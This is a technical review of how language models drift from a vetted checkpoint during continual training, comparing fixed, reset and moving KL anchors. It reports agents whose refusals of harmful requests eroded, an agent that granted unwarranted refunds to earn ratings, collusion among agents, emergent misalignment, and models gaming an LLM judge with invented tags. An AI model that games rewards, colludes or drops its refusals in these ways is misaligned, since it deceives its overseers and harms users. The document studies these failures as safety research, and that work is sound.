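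This doesn't prove that the updates had a consistent direction. A random walk could also produce a steady decline if safe behaviour depends on a particular arrangement of the weights, because moving away from that arrangement in any direction could damage the behaviour. But the experiments on random weight changes below suggest that refusals can survive a good deal of random movement, so a directed push is the more likely explanation.

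An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, because the record of its past actions becomes part of its input. After Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise strategies from its own work over three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved stably until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

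Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also studied drift through an agent's history. They first trained a model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, using either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The agents then worked through easy problems, where answering directly took less work and was usually sufficient, before facing hard ones. The table compares their performance on the hard problems with no such history and at the fifth round, when the history was longest.

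| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both specially trained models started with higher accuracy than the untrained one and ended with lower accuracy. The easy problems pushed the agents toward avoiding the tool, which was sensible there because it saved money, but the agents also avoided it on problems where they needed it.

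A second experiment shows that the direction can depend on whether early attempts succeed. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and could see what the others had done. Colluders profited if enough agents joined in and lost money otherwise. When success required two or four colluders, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and the collusion rate often fell almost to zero. A third experiment, on group bargaining, shows that decline isn't inevitable, since the agents trained with DPO kept to their assigned roles throughout.

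In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that drift in conversations keeps growing. They measured the KL divergence of several models from a fixed reference, GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its prompt. Over 8 to 10 turns, the divergence fluctuated around a stable level, and reminding the models of the goal lowered it. They also regressed each change in divergence on its current value and took a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. A short random walk can easily produce such a slope too, so this is weak evidence of a lasting pull.

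None of these in-context results applies directly to weight updates. When drift comes from the agent's history, the weights are still those of the vetted checkpoint, so deleting the history restores the tested model. After a weight update, the developer needs a saved copy of the tested model to restore it.

### How training data move a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics, such as immigration, during training. They asked 550 questions at intermediate checkpoints and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in one model, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on a dataset of synthetic instructions instead raised the share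 of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but each moved the model towards the stance common in that dataset's answers.

Later training on standard preference data had less effect. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in style rather than in values, so the data didn't push the model's values in a consistent direction. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting drift minimal, although support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO.

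They then created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points, while PPO left it unchanged. The researchers attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, which penalizes distance from the fine-tuned model. Weakening the penalty allowed more drift. This is direct evidence that a fixed anchor can keep a model's values stable when training consistently pushes them in one direction. But the presence of an anchor doesn't by itself predict how much a model will drift. DPO also uses a reference model, yet SimPO, which doesn't, raised support by only 15 points. SimPO's push fades once the preferred answer is more probable than the other by a set margin, so the form of the objective can also limit drift.

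### Equal distances, unequal harm

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four aligned models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in random directions and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. Near the original weights, the models refused as reliably as before. At a certain distance, refusals abruptly collapsed. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals survive the "safety basin".

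Fine-tuning on harmful examples takes a model out of the basin quickly. Llama 2, one of the four models, complied with 0.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 85.2% after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and 95.4% after 100.

The plots for random changes and for fine-tuning use different scales, but a rough calculation can compare them. Peng and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, so 10 examples gave at most 50 updates. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per update. At a common rate of 0.00002, no weight would move much more than 0.001, or about 5% of a typical weight of 0.02. In random directions, they tested changes of up to 50% of the size of each layer's weights. The harmful change was therefore probably much smaller than random changes the model would have tolerated.

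Geometry explains much of this difference. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any given direction. Suppose moving the weights in one direction removes refusals. A random walk of 10,000 unit steps with no bias typically ends about 100 from its start, but only about 0.001 along that direction. Adding a bias of 0.05 per step in that direction moves the weights 500 along it over the same number of steps, so direction matters far more than distance for refusals.

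Noise from real training data may be concentrated in directions that affect behaviour, though. If so, a random walk driven by that noise would do more damage than we would expect from random changes to the weights.

The basin is also wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stays safe over a much larger range of changes along its alignment direction than along harmful directions. The alignment direction is the difference between the model's weights and those of an unaligned version. A limit on total distance in the weights applies equally in every direction, so a limit tight enough to prevent harmful changes also blocks many harmless ones.

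Measuring behaviour instead of weights helps only if the measurement includes the behaviour that matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who split the behavioural change during harmful fine-tuning into parts. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A developer who tracked overall divergence would mostly measure style. A KL penalty on harmful requests, which the vetted checkpoint refuses, would respond much more directly to a loss of refusals.

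### Sudden changes on a smooth path

Narrow training can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced this by training a very small add-on to the weights, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

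Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how well sudden changes in behaviour match changes in the weights. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions jumped soon after the first phase began. The researchers looked for turns in the path of the weights by comparing its direction just before and just after each step. They found a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and concluded that such turns don't consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

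A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its updates are steady, because equal pushes can change a probability by different amounts. In the earlier re-anchoring example, five equal pushes raised the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 11%, and the next five raised it to 60%.

The way researchers score answers can make a change look even sharper. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judging model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a drop in alignment from 80 to 35 wouldn't count. Peng and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so a refusal disappears once another opening becomes slightly more likely than the refusal's. This may account for part of the basin's steep edge.

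A safety score is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to a sudden change. Steady movement away from a fixed anchor on the relevant prompts could give an earlier warning, because the model's probability of refusing can fall for some time before its answers change.

### Drift that developers want

Much directed drift is learning. In the RLVR experiments, an anchor strong enough to remove the consistent part of the movement would have removed most of the gain in accuracy too. The LessWrong post also lists benefits of continual learning for alignment. For example, if a deployed model misbehaves in a situation nobody anticipated, the developer could quickly train it to handle that situation correctly.

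Updates in the same direction can be useful at first and harmful later. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models finish learning the narrow task before misalignment emerges. If this holds more widely, stopping early or limiting total drift could keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm.

The post suggests that a developer could also add a push of their own through regular character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving. It mentions a protocol in Jackson and colleagues (2026) that includes a small amount of this training before each daily redeployment. In the one-dimensional process, suppose that 100 updates a day with a bias of 0.05 move the model by 5, and that each night's training removes a fixed share of the total offset. The offset after each session settles at 45 if that share is 10%, and at 5 if it is 50%. Character training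 works like a fixed anchor here, as long as its target doesn't move with the model.

Experiments give mixed evidence about how strong such a pull can be. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, Llama 2 stayed in the basin and kept refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues applied a short round of safety training after a model had trained itself, but this raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the rate before self-training. Rao and colleagues at first saw misaligned behaviour drop sharply after about 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared once the lengths matched. These results favour adding the counter-pull during the updates over repairing the model afterwards, although the three experiments used different models and tests.

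## What happened when training runs moved the anchor or returned to the start?

A developer who updates a model in rounds can start each round from the latest version, or go back to the original checkpoint and train it again with better data. Going back removes all the drift, along with whatever the model learned in earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the two approaches over four rounds of training.

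### Restarting, continuing and interpolating

In each round, the policy from the previous round wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion weights, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, usually with 70 million weights, and then trained the policy, which had 410 million weights, against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

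The small reward model only approximates the large one, so a policy can score higher on the small model while scoring lower on the large one. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In the first round, it became severe about 200 nats from the original checkpoint, where the large model's scores turned negative.

Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for the later rounds: the original checkpoint, the latest policy, and a mixture of weights. If θ is the policy at the end of a round and θ^start the policy at its beginning, the mixture is

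$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. A smaller η takes the model part of the way back to where the last round began.

Restarting from the original checkpoint was the most robust choice. Scores improved from round to round, although the gains were small after the third, and in the fourth round scores stayed positive even at large divergences. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, each round started further from the original. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average scores did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies whose reward models used the same kind of data mixture improved every time. Interpolation gave steady improvement on average, but it did not catch up with restarting, and the seeds that had over-optimised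 most did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety. When a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, there are few differences to compare, so a better reward model can't easily change the policy's behavior.

Restarting works because what was learned in earlier rounds is kept outside the policy's weights. In the most successful version, each new reward model was trained on the preferences collected in all rounds, so a fresh policy could still benefit from the mistakes of earlier ones. The drawbacks are that the reward model's data grow with every round and the policy has to relearn everything. Wolf and colleagues also warn that restarting limits the gains from longer optimisation. They think interpolation could eventually match restarting, and found that interpolation did much better with a reward model of 160 million weights.

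### Was it the anchor or the starting point?

The runs differed in both their starting point and their anchor. In the restarted runs, the original checkpoint served as both. In the interpolated runs, the KL penalty measured distance from each round's starting weights, so the anchor moved with the starting point. The same presumably holds for runs that continued from the latest policy, since this is the case η = 1, but Wolf and colleagues state it only for interpolation.

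A deployed model with a fixed anchor would combine the two approaches, which none of the three options does. It would continue training from its latest weights, while the penalty is still computed against the vetted checkpoint.

The anchor probably mattered little here. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.0001, so at 200 nats it lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, which is too little to limit a policy's drift unless the reward model's scores barely varied. Restarting limited drift because no policy had more than 6,000 steps to move away from the original. A developer could get the same protection after deployment, without a KL penalty, by retraining from the vetted checkpoint each time, provided each retraining stays short.

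Wolf and colleagues defend their small policy by citing earlier work in which the policy's size did not affect the shape of the over-optimisation curve. That work covered only one round of training, so it does not show whether a larger policy would recover in later rounds. Their own experiments ran for four rounds, which is few for a model that keeps learning, and used a simulated judge, which is more consistent than people are. The improvement with a larger reward model suggests that the damage from continuing depends heavily on the quality of the reward.

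### The case for moving the anchor

Developers who move the anchor usually want training to last longer. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. They report that, as training went on, the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss, and the policy's updates shrank. They responded by replacing the anchor with a recent snapshot of the policy and simultaneously clearing the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that AdamW uses to scale each update.

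Liu and colleagues reset the anchor mainly when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving. They call the resets periodic, but there was no fixed schedule. Training consisted of eight successive runs with at least three resets, one before the second run and two during the sixth and seventh.

The final model improved on the starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets even on easy problems.

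These gains came from the whole recipe, and there is less evidence that the resets themselves helped. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its validation score on programming contests dropped sharply, whereas training that resumed after a reset kept improving. But the reset changed both the anchor and the optimiser's state, and clearing the optimiser's state alone might have restored stability. Later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of sampled answers. The team chose when to intervene by watching validation scores, which may have raised the reported scores because the validation set shared some benchmarks with the final evaluation.

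It is also surprising that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 could dominate the reward part of the objective. One possible reason is that GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group of answers, so while the ratios are close to 1, the reward part is close to zero even when its gradient is large. A small KL term then looks big next to it. Finding out whether the anchor was really holding the model back would require comparing the gradients of the two terms.

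The team also reset the anchor after sudden spikes in KL divergence, some of which could come from the way GRPO estimates the divergence. Suppose the model samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.1% and the anchor gives 50%. With the formula that Liu and colleagues use, this one token adds about 493 nats to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues say the penalty mainly keeps training stable and the answers varied. In a separate experiment, the model's answers lost variety more slowly with the small penalty than without it, which supports this view. A recent snapshot can serve as the anchor for this purpose as well as the original model can, perhaps better. It can't keep the model close to the version that a developer tested, but they didn't want that, because they regarded much of the divergence from the starting model as beneficial.

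### A direct test of anchor resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a fixed anchor with one that they replaced with the current policy after a set number of steps. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using GRPO and a learned reward model. They used a larger reward model to measure how often each model's summary was better than a reference summary.

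| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed anchor | Anchor resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave clearly better results in three of the four cases. According to the formula for repeated re-anchoring, resets should be no better than a fixed anchor with a weaker penalty, because both have the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with the smaller Pythia model by trying many penalty strengths, but none of the strengths matched the resets. The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it found the exact optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

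Their explanation is based on the gradient, which was large after each reset, when the reward rose quickly, and shrank once the reward levelled off. They take the shrinking as a sign that the model had moved to a flat region, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward. At the same time, the reward model scored the policy's answers more accurately. In their theory, similar answers have similar true quality. If a reward model gives two such answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, and a policy in a flat region produces fewer of these pairs. Their proof assumes that actions vary continuously, but tokens do not, so for language models the support comes from the experiments.

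If this explanation is right, resets help only when training continues for some time after the reward stops rising. Resetting earlier would move the anchor without this benefit.

The advantage did not carry over to a second task, following general instructions. With a version of GPT-4.1 as the judge, resets and a fixed anchor scored about the same for models with 0.5 billion weights (17.4% against 16.9%) and 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%). With 3 billion weights, the fixed anchor did better, at 52.8% against 49.2%. These runs used early stopping, which may have left less over-optimisation for the resets to prevent. Resets also made little difference to DPO on the summaries, where win rates rose or fell by less than 2 points.

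Ackermann and colleagues got their best results on general instructions by removing the anchor and penalising large gradients directly. The models reached 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. So the benefit they attribute to resets doesn't require a moving anchor, and a developer could in principle combine the gradient penalty with a fixed anchor.

The results on summaries seem to contradict those of Wolf and colleagues, whose policies got worse when training continued from the latest version. The results may differ because of the model's condition when the anchor moved. Wolf and colleagues' policies had already over-optimised in the first round, so a new anchor preserved the fault. In the run that Ackermann and colleagues examined closely, the reward model was becoming more accurate before each reset.

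### Training without a penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues name the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and note that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. Liu and colleagues accept dropping it mainly for base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, since training without it could do more harm to a model that already reasons coherently.

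Whether an anchor is needed depends strongly on how easily the model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a language model with 1.5 billion weights was given the correct answer and rated them from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems.

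| Training method | 0.5 billion weights, program | 1.5 billion, program | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Fixed anchor | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty, no anchor | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the models did at least as well without an anchor as with one. When the judge rated them, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability without an anchor, and a fixed anchor prevented this. Models trained without an anchor learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high ratings for wrong answers.

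This comparison did not include anchor resets, although an anchor mattered more here than in any of the others. In theory, each reset brings the optimum closer to that of the unpenalised run. It is unknown how many resets the larger model could have gone through before it began to exploit the judge.

Training without a penalty can undo some of what a model has learned, even when the reward comes from a reliable checker. In another experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell slightly to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest questions kept rising.

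### Resets triggered by the distance travelled

Sometimes the developer wants a large change that a fixed anchor would hinder. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching models that normally reason in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. Correct answers earned a bonus if enough of their reasoning steps were in the target language, and the required share rose from 10% to 95% during training.

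Such a switch produces a large KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model had a 30% chance of writing each step in the target language, independently of the other steps, a model that always wrote 20 steps in that language would be 24 nats away from it, even if its answers were otherwise unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found that an initial KL constraint slowed the switch to the target language, so they moved the anchor to the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, and then applied a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, their model with 4 billion weights gave answers that were correct and consistently in the target language 32.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the best alternative. For a model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 37.1% and 34.0%. The larger model also answered 45.0% of the questions correctly in English,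 almost as many as a model trained only for correctness (46.1%).

Performance fell substantially when Wang and colleagues removed the resets, but they also removed the KL penalty in that run, so either change could have caused the drop. A run that kept the penalty but never moved the anchor would separate the two effects.

This trigger is backwards for a deployed model, where crossing a divergence threshold would normally be a reason for the developer to stop and test the model again. Here, crossing the threshold makes the current policy the new reference and resets the measured divergence to zero, so the more the model drifts, the more often its anchor moves.

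After the anchor is reset, the KL figure no longer measures how far the model is from the original. If the anchor resets at a threshold of 0.2, a chart of the divergence would climb to about 0.2, drop to zero and climb again. After three resets and a fourth climb to the threshold, the model's divergence from the original could be about 0.8 if the four stretches went in independent directions, or about 3.2 if they all went the same way, using the approximation for small changes. The chart would look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer has to keep the original checkpoint and measure from it as well, even if the training penalty is no longer measured from it.

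Reward cannot replace held-out scores in deciding when to move the anchor. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A rule that moved the anchor whenever the reward improved would have kept accepting worse models. Liu and colleagues' rule used held-out scores, so it could have caught the fall, but only in abilities their validation set covered.

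A low divergence from the vetted checkpoint can also hide a loss of variety. As Yuan and colleagues explain, the usual penalty responds when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but it lets the model stop producing some of the reference's outputs. Suppose the vetted checkpoint gives two answers equally often and the updated model has dropped one of them. The usual divergence is then only 0.69 nats, while the divergence in the opposite order is infinite. The opposite order would therefore be better for detecting the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues saw in policies that kept training.

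### What these experiments say about safety

The studies that moved the anchor measured how well the models did their tasks. Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues used scores or verdicts from other models as a stand-in for human preferences. Liu and colleagues reported benchmark results, and Wang and colleagues reported accuracy and the language of the reasoning. None tested whether the final model still refused harmful requests or expressed the same values as the original. A higher held-out score is good evidence that a model has learned its task, but weak evidence about behaviour the test doesn't cover.

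Two other papers from 2026 deal more directly with safety, but neither compares fixed and moving anchors over a long run. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* studies how adapting a model to a task changes its alignment, and tests whether a KL penalty with a frozen reference reduces the change. It uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes models' willingness to disclose their own failures unstable. Its main GRPO runs lasted 300 steps and had no anchor, though some further runs altered the reference term. To isolate the effect of chance, the researchers restored a saved checkpoint and trained from it again with the same prompts in the same order, changing only the random numbers used to sample answers.

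The most relevant evidence on values is still the PPO experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, in which a weaker penalty allowed more drift. If re-anchoring acts like a weaker penalty, it should also allow more drift in values. But it may not act like one, because in the summarisation experiments a weaker penalty and a moving anchor led to clearly different models.

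## Do slowly moving anchors stop drift or only slow it?

An anchor that slowly follows the model makes drift slower but doesn't limit how far it can go. The usual design is the EMA anchor, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the model's past weights. After each update, the anchor moves a small part of the way towards the model:

$$\text{anchor}_{t+1}=\eta\,\text{anchor}_t+(1-\eta)\,\text{model}_t$$

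Here η is the averaging coefficient, not a learning rate. With η = 1 the anchor never moves, and with η = 0 it is always the previous version of the model. With η = 0.99 it is a weighted average of past versions, with a mean age of about 100 updates. The vetted checkpoint's weight in this average falls to 37% after 100 updates and to 0.004% after 1,000.

The idea of a slowly moving anchor comes from deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict future rewards partly from its own predictions. A slowly changing copy of the network, called a target network, supplies those predictions so that the targets don't shift with every update. Zhang and Ba use an EMA anchor as the counterpart of a target network in language-model training. It is meant to make training stable and effective, which doesn't require the model to stay near its starting point.

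### The speed of drift under an EMA anchor

In the one-dimensional process used earlier, each update adds a bias b and the anchor's pull removes a fraction k of the gap between model and anchor. Zhang and Ba write this fraction as αβλ, where α is the learning rate, β the strength of the penalty and λ the curvature (the Fisher information in that direction). They assume that the push and the curvature change very slowly. The gap d then follows

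$$d_{t+1}=(\eta-k)\,d_t+b,\qquad\text{and settles at}\qquad d^*=\frac{b}{1-\eta+k}$$

Zhang and Ba give this settled gap but not the speed at which the model keeps moving. The speed follows from the update rule. Each update moves the model by b and the pull takes back kd*, so the net movement is

$$b-k\,d^*=b\cdot\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+k}$$

The model and its anchor therefore move together at a constant fraction of the speed the model would have without an anchor. The fraction is zero only when the anchor is fixed (η = 1). It is one half when η = 0.99 and k = 0.01.

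A developer can also keep the anchor still and replace it with the current model every m updates. Between replacements the model approaches an offset of b/k from its anchor, so each interval adds

$$\frac{b}{k}\Big(1-(1-k)^m\Big)$$

The table gives calculated positions after 10,000 updates with a bias of 0.05, noise of 1 and k = 0.01.

| Anchor | Average offset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
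| None | 500 | 100 |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 251 | 50 |
| Reset every 400 updates | 123 | 35 |
| Reset every 1,000 updates | 50 | 22 |
| EMA, η = 0.999 | 50 | 12 |
| Fixed | 5 | 7 |

If training continued for another 10,000 updates, the average offset would roughly double in every row except the fixed anchor's, which would stay the same.

When resets are far apart, the total drift depends on how many there are, because each stretch between resets adds about b/k, or 5 in the example, however long it lasts. Three resets divide a run into four stretches, so the model ends about 20 from the start. When resets are frequent, the pull toward the anchor has little time to act. With a reset every 160 updates, the model drifts about as fast as it does with the EMA anchor at η = 0.99.

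An EMA anchor with η = 0.999 produces the same average drift as an anchor reset every 1,000 updates, but the resets leave nearly twice the random spread. Each reset makes the model's chance offset at that moment permanent, while the EMA averages the offsets from many moments.

Because k depends on the curvature, the fraction also differs between directions in the weights. Where k is close to zero, the model moves at almost full speed, but in a direction with k = 0.1, an EMA anchor with η = 0.99 reduces the speed to 9% of full speed. So, like a fixed anchor, the EMA anchor slows changes in behaviour more than changes in the weights.

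### What remains after a push ends

The model also permanently keeps the same fraction of a single push. Suppose one unusual batch of data moves the model by 1. The anchor pulls the model back, but the anchor also moves towards the model, and with η = 0.99 both settle at 0.5. A fixed anchor would eventually have pulled the model all the way back.

After 10,000 updates with a steady bias, the model is at 251 and the EMA anchor is just under 249. If the developer then corrects the source of the bias, the two meet at 250, so almost all of the drift remains.

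The same fraction applies to noise, so the standard deviation in the table also halves. An EMA anchor slows the random and directed parts of drift equally, so the bias still overtakes the noise after about 400 updates, as it does without an anchor. Only a strong enough fixed anchor keeps the bias from overtaking the noise.

If the reward is constant, its push eventually fades and the model can stop. It can stop only where its gap from the anchor is zero, because otherwise the anchor would still be moving. At zero gap the penalty exerts no pull, so the reward's push must also be zero. These are the same resting points that training without a penalty would have. This agrees with the earlier result for repeated re-anchoring, where a moving anchor delays the model's arrival at the unpenalised optimum but doesn't change that optimum.

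### Why the measured divergence stays flat

Training software usually reports the KL divergence between the model and its current anchor. Under a steady push, this figure levels off while the model keeps moving away from the vetted checkpoint. In the example with η = 0.99, the gap between the model and its anchor reaches 95% of its final value of 2.5 after about 150 updates. A chart of the divergence would look flat from then on, although the total offset from the checkpoint grows from about 5 to 251 by update 10,000.

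Comparing two runs by this figure can be just as misleading. With η = 0.999, the gap settles at 4.5 instead of 2.5, so the reported divergence is 3.3 times as high, but the model drifts only a fifth as far. Zhang and Ba derive the first of these effects, that a larger η raises the settled divergence unless the developer strengthens the penalty or lowers the learning rate.

Their stability condition has a similar limitation, because it only concerns the distance between the model and its anchor. They show that this distance converges as long as k is less than 1 + η, oscillating on the way if k is above η. The model can still move far while the condition holds, as it does in the example, where it travels 250 units.

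An EMA anchor needs no more memory than a fixed one, because training with a penalty already requires a second set of weights. But updating the average overwrites those weights, so the developer needs a separate copy of the vetted checkpoint to measure total drift.

### What an EMA anchor did for accuracy

Zhang and Ba first trained a model with 3 billion weights to answer questions with the help of a search engine. They compared ordinary GRPO, which has a fixed anchor, with GRPO that uses an EMA anchor. The average score over seven sets of questions was 31.2% with the fixed anchor and 34.8% with the EMA anchor. Scores were higher with the EMA anchor on every set, by between 0.3 and 6.6 percentage points.

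They then added a second technique, a better estimate of the KL divergence. It computes the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and samples only from the rest. This raised the average further, to 41.6%, so the estimator contributed more than the anchor did. (The abstract gives the combined relative gain as 35.6%, but the results table and Zhang and Ba's conference abstract both give 33.3%.)

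A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 50.8% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, with GRPO and 53.9% with the new method. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the anchor, because the experiments section attributes it to the EMA anchor while the abstract attributes it to both techniques. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that its answers stayed more varied.

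The search results are reasonable evidence that an EMA anchor can help a model learn a task. But the table has no run with a fixed anchor and a weaker penalty, so the gain could come partly from restraining the model less. Some penalty seems necessary, since Zhang and Ba found that training all the weights without one led to collapse.

The paper doesn't report how far its models moved from the starting model, so the formula for speed remains untested. It recommends an η between 0.9 and 0.95 and refreshes the anchor every 10 iterations, which is close to using an η of 0.99 to 0.995 at every step. With k = 0.01, the model would drift at roughly a third to a half of its unanchored speed.

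The real k may be much smaller than 0.01. The learning rate was one millionth and the penalty coefficient was 0.001, so with plain gradient steps k would reach 0.01 only in directions with a curvature of 10 million. The optimiser rescales the gradients, which makes the true value hard to infer. If k is far below 1 − η, the EMA anchor barely slows drift.

Researchers have also used EMA anchors outside language models. *EMAgnet* (2026) applies one to self-play in large games and cites earlier work in several areas of reinforcement learning where such anchors improved performance and stability. Perolat and colleagues found that a fixed reference can lead to the wrong solution in games, so it helps if the reference eventually stops pulling on the model.

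### TR-DPO and the cost of forgetting the start

EMA anchors for language models go back at least to *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TR-DPO. This method moves the anchor during DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One version mixes a little of the current model into the anchor at every step, and the other replaces the anchor with the current model at fixed intervals. Neither version keeps a term that refers to the original model.

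The soft version's anchor moves quickly. In most of the experiments on specific tasks, it moved 60% of the way to the model at each step, which corresponds to an η of 0.4. After ten steps, the original model's weight in the anchor is 0.01%. In the one-dimensional process, the model would move at 98% of its unanchored speed with an anchor this fast, and at 19% with the hard version's reset every 512 steps.

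Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to prevent over-optimisation, which also occurs in DPO even though DPO has no separate reward model. For each pair of answers, let M be how much the model has raised the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one, compared with the anchor. The DPO loss is −log σ(βM), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss flattens as M grows, and its curvature with respect to βM falls from 0.25 at βM = 0 to 0.045 at βM = 3.

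Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this flattening can trap the model in a harmful pattern. DPO often makes both answers less probable, which moves probability to answers that aren't in the data. Once the loss is flat, training has trouble reversing this shift. Moving the anchor to the current model resets M to zero and restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, plain DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences.

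They also tried moving anchors with two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO sets a target value for M instead of always rewarding a larger M, and KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table shows win rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to general instructions. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Fixed anchor | Soft updates | Hard updates |
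|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the figures for fixed anchors from another team's experiments, whose setup they copied. Their own direct comparisons were less one-sided. With a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights, soft updates lost to plain DPO on both dialogue (35.0% wins, 40.6% losses) and summarisation (40.0% wins, 47.8% losses), while hard updates beat plain DPO on both.

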